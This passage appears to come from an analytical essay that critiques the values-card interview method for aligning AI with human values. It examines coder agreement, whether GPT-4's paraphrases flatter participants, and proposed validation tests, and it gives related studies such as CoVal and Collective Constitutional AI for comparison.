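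The paper reports no blind second coder for the instrumental test, the ideology rating or the merging. The project's other published material doesn't report one either. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* describes a chatbot that double-checks that it isn't "incepting" values in people's minds or finding one that just sounds good, but gives no data on how well the checks work. The institute's *Prompt Collaboratory*, an undated page for developing prompts, has "None yet" under its heading for prompts that evaluate the quality of new cards, but the page may predate the trial.

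The natural defence is that participants are the best judges of their own cards. A participant knows her own reasons and may recognize something in the card that she hadn't managed to express, while a second coder has only the transcript. If two coders agreed on a card and she rejected it, most people would side with her. Participants also rated the interviews more highly than two other groups of 300 rated a comment-voting process based on Collective Constitutional AI. So the participants' endorsement isn't just politeness towards any exercise that asks for opinions, though the interviews also gave them far more personal attention.

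One objection to the interviews is that people may accept a flattering paraphrase of their values. A values card is well written, describes its owner's motive as thoughtful and comes at the end of an attentive conversation. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people respond to a chatbot's account of their values, separates perceived from actual alignment because a persuasive explanation can sway a person's judgement. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that when a method records values as plain text after a long dialogue, it is hard to tell what users would have reported themselves from what the model suggested and they accepted. Klingefjord and Lowe co-wrote that article, and the concern applies to their interviews too.

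Participants in the trial were also quite willing to accept other people's cards. When they chose which values ChatGPT would be wise to apply to their question, they picked 38.2% of the cards from the same question and 38.3% of those from the other two questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalize to new situations, but the result would be the same if many cards were too vague to belong to any particular situation. Both explanations are harder to test because participants saw cards selected for similarity to their own.

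The paper describes a third endorsement figure, 89%, in two ways. Participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought theirs had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere the paper cites this result as showing that 89% of those with a "less wise" value endorsed the wiser one over their own. Only the first description fits the question participants were asked, because someone can accept a vote as fair without changing their mind.

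A participant's rejection of a card is therefore more informative than their approval, because a participant who says a card misrepresents them is almost certainly right, whereas approval shows only that they find the wording acceptable. Researchers could make approval more informative by asking each person to choose among four cards without knowing where they came from: their own card, written by GPT-4, one that a second coder wrote from the same transcript, and two from people who had started with a similar answer. If the cards were equally appealing and nobody could tell them apart, about 25% of people would pick their own. The test should leave out titles and summaries, which Klingefjord and colleagues, in a talk on the work, describe as generated and "not super important". If many people preferred the second coder's card to GPT-4's, that would reveal a problem that can't be detected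 by asking only whether they approve of their own card.

Researchers could also interview the same people twice with differently worded prompts. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the paper's announcement, asked whether the team had data on how changes to the process affect the results. The paper compares the interviews with voting on comments, but not with other versions of the interview.

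### Comments in people's own words

Klingefjord and colleagues argue for interviewing people, starting from the mixture of policies, goals and vague aspirations they see in the comments from Collective Constitutional AI. One comment is that the AI "should always do the right thing", which almost anybody could support. Another is that it should rectify historical injustices and systemic biases in its algorithms, which could be a goal or a policy. The researchers don't classify each comment or report having anyone else do so, but their general point is convincing.

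Votes are also hard to interpret. The researchers ask whether someone who upvotes a comment must hold a particular value, and whether its other supporters hold the same one. Two people can upvote "The AI should be fun" for different reasons, one because they want to enjoy the conversation and the other because they think children will learn more from it. The votes record only that both people agree with the sentence.

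One reply is that participants' own words need less interpretation. A person wrote the comment, so anyone who disputes a reading of it can check the original. A values card records GPT-4's interpretation as the participant's value. The "Religious Adherence" participant's own words include the condition she cared about, but her card omits it.

This is a good reason to keep the transcript attached to the card, and the researchers say that each winning value can be traced to individual participants' input. But anyone who counts comments or acts on them also has to interpret them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded 1,500 people's descriptions of a well-behaved AI and found that 49% asked for truthfulness. Some of these people wanted to hear all sides, some wanted expert sources, and others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. A chatbot that deferred to experts would satisfy some of them and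 annoy others.

The two human coders reached a kappa of only 0.49. They seem to have disagreed mainly because each consistently interpreted certain codes, such as "Helpful, Friendship & Love", in a different way. The researchers suggest that developing the codebook together would help. On the full set of responses, kappa between the first coder and the model was 0.51. The model assigned codes more liberally, yet nine of its ten most frequent values were also in the human coder's top ten. A ranking of what the public wants can therefore stay much the same even when coders often disagree about individual people.

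*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports much higher agreement on open-ended answers about AI. Two researchers each developed codes from 20 responses, met to merge their codebooks, and then independently coded 30 new responses. Alpha was 0.87 for one question and 0.89 for another. Adding Claude Opus 4.7 as a third coder lowered alpha to 0.82 and 0.84. Since alpha for three coders is roughly the average over the three pairs, alpha between a researcher and the model was probably about 0.80.

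These figures aren't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.49, because the codes came from the answers instead of a theory of values, and the coders had written the definitions together. Thirty responses are also too few to test rare codes. Still, the result suggests that statements about AI aren't too ambiguous to code consistently. Part of the difficulty in the other study probably came from fitting people's requests to a list of human values that wasn't designed for chatbots.

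### A stricter definition of a value

Edelman and colleagues draw on the weaknesses of written comments to argue more broadly for "thick models of value". These models specify what can count as a value but not which values people should hold, much as grammar constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. Values cards are one example.

They contrast this approach with two common ones. Recording only preferences doesn't show whether someone made a choice from conviction or under social pressure. Recording plain text doesn't show whether a slogan such as "Family Values" has a considered view behind it. They argue that follow-up questions alone don't solve the problem, because a model without a definition of a value can't identify an adequate answer.

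This last argument is persuasive. With a definition, an interviewer knows when to stop asking, and two coders have the same question to answer. They may still disagree, as did the experts who labelled news articles with Schwartz's carefully defined values. The "Religious Adherence" interview also had a definition, yet it produced items that don't clearly meet that definition.

A richer definition may also give the model more to suggest. In one of the article's examples, a user says they are interested in healthy living, and an AI assistant clarifies what they care about, perhaps vitality and joy in physical activity rather than better biomarkers. Many people would agree that they value vitality and joy if an assistant suggested it, including some who had only wanted to lower their cholesterol. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that it is an open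 question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used prediction to test statements of people's values. They collected explicit criteria behind people's preferences between AI responses to contested prompts, and found that scores based on those criteria could predict human rankings outside the original data. A criterion can't pass this test just by sounding appealing, though the test doesn't measure agreement between coders.

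Researchers could test values cards the same way. Someone who hasn't seen the interview would read a participant's card and predict which of two ChatGPT responses that participant would prefer. For the "Religious Adherence" card, both responses could be to a Muslim who is losing his faith, with only one encouraging him to keep it. A reader of the card would expect the participant to prefer that one, but her own words suggest that she would reject it.
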